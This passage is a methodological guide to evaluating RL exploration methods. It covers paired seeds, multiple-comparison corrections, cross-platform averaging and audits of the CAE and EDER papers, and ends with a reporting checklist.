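Pairing the runs of two methods can reduce the number of runs an experiment needs. The evaluator gives both runs in each pair the same random starting conditions, then analyses the differences within pairs. If some starting conditions are hard for both methods, the difficulty cancels out. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* pairs all 50 seeds this way and computes its bootstrap intervals on the 50 differences.

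Giving two agents the same seed number doesn't guarantee that their runs are paired. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an agent with an extra network head, which draws more random numbers when it starts up. If the environment uses the same random number generator, the two agents start in different places. They recommend separate generators for agent and environment. In Habitat, every agent should also face the same list of test houses and starting positions. Pairing helps less when success depends mainly on the agent's own random actions.

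Comparing many methods or games produces false discoveries. With 60 Atari games and a 5% error rate, a useless bonus will appear to make a difference on about three games. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of comparisons. Five comparisons with a baseline would therefore use 99% intervals instead of 95%. For large studies, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of claimed differences that are false. Choosing one main comparison in advance is easier than either correction.

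The time limit on an episode also affects the spread of scores. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The algorithm looked better and more consistent with the 200-step limit because resets freed agents that had got stuck. Getting stuck is a failure of exploration, so a short limit can hide the failures that an exploration benchmark is meant to measure.

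### Why scores from different platforms don't belong in one average

Atari scores are points, MuJoCo returns depend on reward weights that a designer chose, and coverage is a fraction between 0 and 1. Averaging these results requires putting them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which method ranks first.

Suppose method P scores 9,506 on Montezuma's Revenge and covers 40% of a test house, while method Q scores 4,753 and covers 80%. The game score can be divided by the human reference of 4,753 or by GowU's 196,312, the best result without built-in knowledge of the game. Both are reasonable, but they reverse the result:

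| Reference for the game score | P's average | Q's average |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | (2.00 + 0.40) / 2 = 1.20 | (1.00 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.90 |
| GowU | (0.05 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.22 | (0.02 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.41 |

Ranks and probabilities of improvement avoid the problem of combining scores in different units, but the tasks still have to be weighted. If 55 Atari games, six MuJoCo tasks and one Habitat test are weighted equally, Atari accounts for 89% of the result and Habitat for less than 2%. Percentage gains can also mislead, because a small gain on a very low score can appear large.

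The more basic objection is that the platforms test different abilities. RND does well on Montezuma's Revenge and poorly in unseen houses, while E3B does the opposite. Averaging results across the two platforms would hide this difference. Experiments by Voelcker and colleagues on different versions of Hopper showed that even a single platform can be too broad.

A better summary has one row for each platform and ability, giving its measure, the difference from an agent without a bonus, and an interval for that difference. Averages are still useful within a row, such as an IQM over MiniHack tasks that score success in the same way. The conclusion can then be as specific as the evidence, for example that the bonus helps agents find rare rewards in fixed games, makes no clear difference in locomotion tasks with dense rewards, and helps agents see more of unseen houses.

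### An audit of CAE

Li tested a method called CAE on dense-reward MuJoCo tasks, sparse-reward MiniHack tasks and Habitat without task reward. CAE takes features from the agent's existing value network and computes a bonus much like E3B's, with a square root added. A second version, CAE+, also trains a small inverse model, which adds less than 1% to the parameter count.

Neither CAE nor CAE+ succeeded on all three platforms, though the abstract presents them together. CAE improved most MuJoCo scores, but it covered slightly less than E3B on Habitat, and its mean reward was negative on three MiniHack tasks. CAE+ did well on MiniHack and Habitat, but Li didn't run it on MuJoCo.

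Li added CAE to SAC, TD3 and PPO on six MuJoCo tasks with five seeds, and reports a mean improvement of 33.1% for SAC. The last column below gives a 95% interval for each difference, computed with Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. Li never defines the ± values in the paper, so they are taken here to be standard deviations between seeds.

| Task | SAC | SAC with CAE | Gain | Difference, 95% interval |
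|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 61 | 161 | 164% | 100 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 2,908 | 3,188 | 9.6% | 280 ± 800 |
| Walker2d | 4,362 | 4,742 | 8.7% | 380 ± 655 |
| Ant | 4,846 | 5,482 | 13.1% | 636 ± 1,600 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,154 | 11,587 | 3.9% | 433 ± 640 |
| Humanoid | 5,261 | 5,218 | −0.8% | −43 ± 306 |

Swimmer accounts for most of the average gain, which falls to 6.9% without it. Of the 18 comparisons with SAC, TD3 and PPO, only Swimmer with SAC and Swimmer with TD3 have intervals that exclude zero.

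CAE was ahead in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but tuning could produce many small gains like these even if CAE had no real benefit. Li set the weight of the bonus separately for every task and algorithm, while the baselines kept the default settings of a public code library. For TD3 the weight ranges from 0.1 on Swimmer to 6.0 on Humanoid, and for PPO it includes values as specific as 0.13 and 0.14. The paper doesn't report how many weights Li tried or whether the final runs used new seeds.

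On MiniHack, CAE+ beat E3B on all nine tasks, with three seeds each. If the methods were equally good, CAE+ would win all nine by chance in about one of 512 experiments. This is fairly good evidence that CAE+ beats E3B as Li ran it.

The size of the gains is harder to judge. The largest, 348%, comes from a task where E3B scored −0.31 and CAE+ scored 0.77:

$$\frac{0.77 - (-0.31)}{0.31} = 3.48.$$

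A percentage gain over a negative score has no useful meaning. If E3B had scored even lower, at −1, the same formula would have given a smaller gain of 177%. The plain difference of 1.08 is the number to report.

**Habitat.** After 100 million steps, coverage was 0.69 ± 0.074 for CAE+, 0.51 ± 0.097 for E3B and 0.49 ± 0.102 for CAE, over three seeds. If ± is the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error of the difference between CAE+ and E3B is

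$$\sqrt{\frac{0.074^2 + 0.097^2}{3}} \approx 0.070.$$

Welch's method gives 3.7 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.86, so the 95% interval is 0.18 ± 0.20, or −0.02 to 0.38. The data are consistent with both a very large improvement and no improvement. Because ± is not defined, it could also be a standard error, which would widen the interval to 0.18 ± 0.35, or the half-width of a 95% interval, which would make the result 0.18 ± 0.08 and the improvement clear.

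CAE+ probably covers more than E3B, since the estimated gain is large. Five seeds with the same mean and spread would have given 0.18 ± 0.13, which excludes zero. Anyone who repeats the experiment should fix the number of seeds beforehand, because adding seeds until the interval excludes zero raises the chance of a false positive.

Li concludes, without rerunning them, that CAE+ also beats ICM, RND, RIDE and NovelD, because E3B had beaten them in earlier work. This would follow for the average scores if every method had run under the same conditions, but the earlier Habitat agents trained for 225 million steps and Li's for 100 million. RND or ICM may learn faster at first or do better in the newer code. The conclusion also carries the uncertainty of both comparisons.

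The E3B experiment on Habitat didn't include RIDE, so there is no earlier RIDE result to build on. On MiniHack, E3B was no longer the best baseline, because Henaff and colleagues had already improved on it in 2023 by multiplying its bonus by RND's, in a paper that Li cites. On Habitat that product did slightly worse than E3B, so E3B was the right main baseline there. CAE+ probably still covers more than RND in unseen houses, but measuring the difference would require rerunning RND in the same code.

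### An audit of diversity-based replay

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-based Experience Replay for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also used Atari, MuJoCo and Habitat. Their method, EDER, changes which stored experiences the agent learns from. It cuts each recorded path into short segments and gives a segment a high score if its states point in different directions. For a segment of two states, scaled to length 1 and separated by an angle $\theta$, the score is

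$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\theta \\ \cos\theta & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta.$$

Two states at right angles score 1 and two that are 10° apart score 0.03, so the agent rarely learns from stretches where the state changes little.

EDER adds no exploration bonus, and the agent still chooses actions using DQN, or the related algorithm DDPG for continuous actions, with their usual random noise. Like EDER, the baselines are ways of replaying experience. They include prioritised replay and hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. Zhao and colleagues do not compare EDER with exploration methods such as RND, ICM or E3B.

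| Platform | Tasks | Measure | What the paper gives on variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 18 games, none of the seven hard ones with sparse reward | Game score | No spread or number of seeds |
| MuJoCo | Two Fetch arm tasks and two tasks of turning an object in a robot hand, all with sparse reward | Success rate | Five seeds |
| Habitat | Finding a target object in a home, an office and a commercial space from HM3D | Success rate | An undefined ± |

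The Atari results are close to useless for judging exploration. Zhao and colleagues mention a large improvement on Montezuma's Revenge in the appendix but give no score. Their scores for plain DQN also match those in DeepMind's 2015 DQN paper for nearly every game. DeepMind's agents trained for 200 million frames, whereas Zhao and colleagues give a limit of one million steps for all of theirs. They probably took the scores from the older paper, in which case the training conditions differ.

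The Habitat experiment measures success at finding an object rather than coverage, and the paper doesn't describe separate training and test houses. EDER's success rate was 64.0% in the home, 74.5% in the office and 68.4% in the commercial space. The best results from other replay methods in the same settings were 55.0%, 54.0% and 59.5%.

One of the paper's ablations gives a rough idea of how much these figures vary for reasons unrelated to the method. Zhao and colleagues ran EDER without Cholesky decomposition, a faster way of computing the same determinant. Removing it should affect only the running time, but success fell by 3.9 points in the home, 6.5 in the office and 9.9 in the commercial space. The unexplained drop in the commercial space is larger than EDER's 8.9-point lead over the best baseline there. The office result is more convincing because EDER's lead was 20.5 points.

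Better replay can still improve exploration indirectly, because an agent that learns faster from a rare success returns to that place sooner. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could record one agent's experience and train a new agent on that fixed recording with each replay method, so that any difference would come from replay alone. Logging how many distinct states each agent visits during ordinary training would show whether EDER also changes what the agent finds. Without such tests, the paper's results are evidence about learning from stored experience and don't belong in a ranking of exploration bonuses.

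### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ability tested, the main comparison and the main measure, all chosen before the final runs |
| Versions | The exact method behind each result, with variants such as CAE and CAE+ kept apart |
| Baselines | The same learner without the bonus, and which baselines are reruns and which are published scores |
| Tuning | The number of settings tried for each method, the tasks used, and whether settings differ by task |
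| Seeds | The number of training runs per method and task, with new seeds for the final runs |
| Failures | The share of runs that found the reward, with a Wilson interval |
| Spread | A definition of every ±, and every individual score if there are ten runs or fewer |
| Difference | An interval for the difference between methods, in the task's own units, with percentages only for positive baselines |
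| Aggregates | IQM, performance profile and probability of improvement within one platform, next to the separate scores on hard tasks |
| Many comparisons | The number of comparisons and any correction |
| Platforms | A separate result for each, with no overall average |
| Data | The final score and learning curve of every run, and the code that produced the tables |
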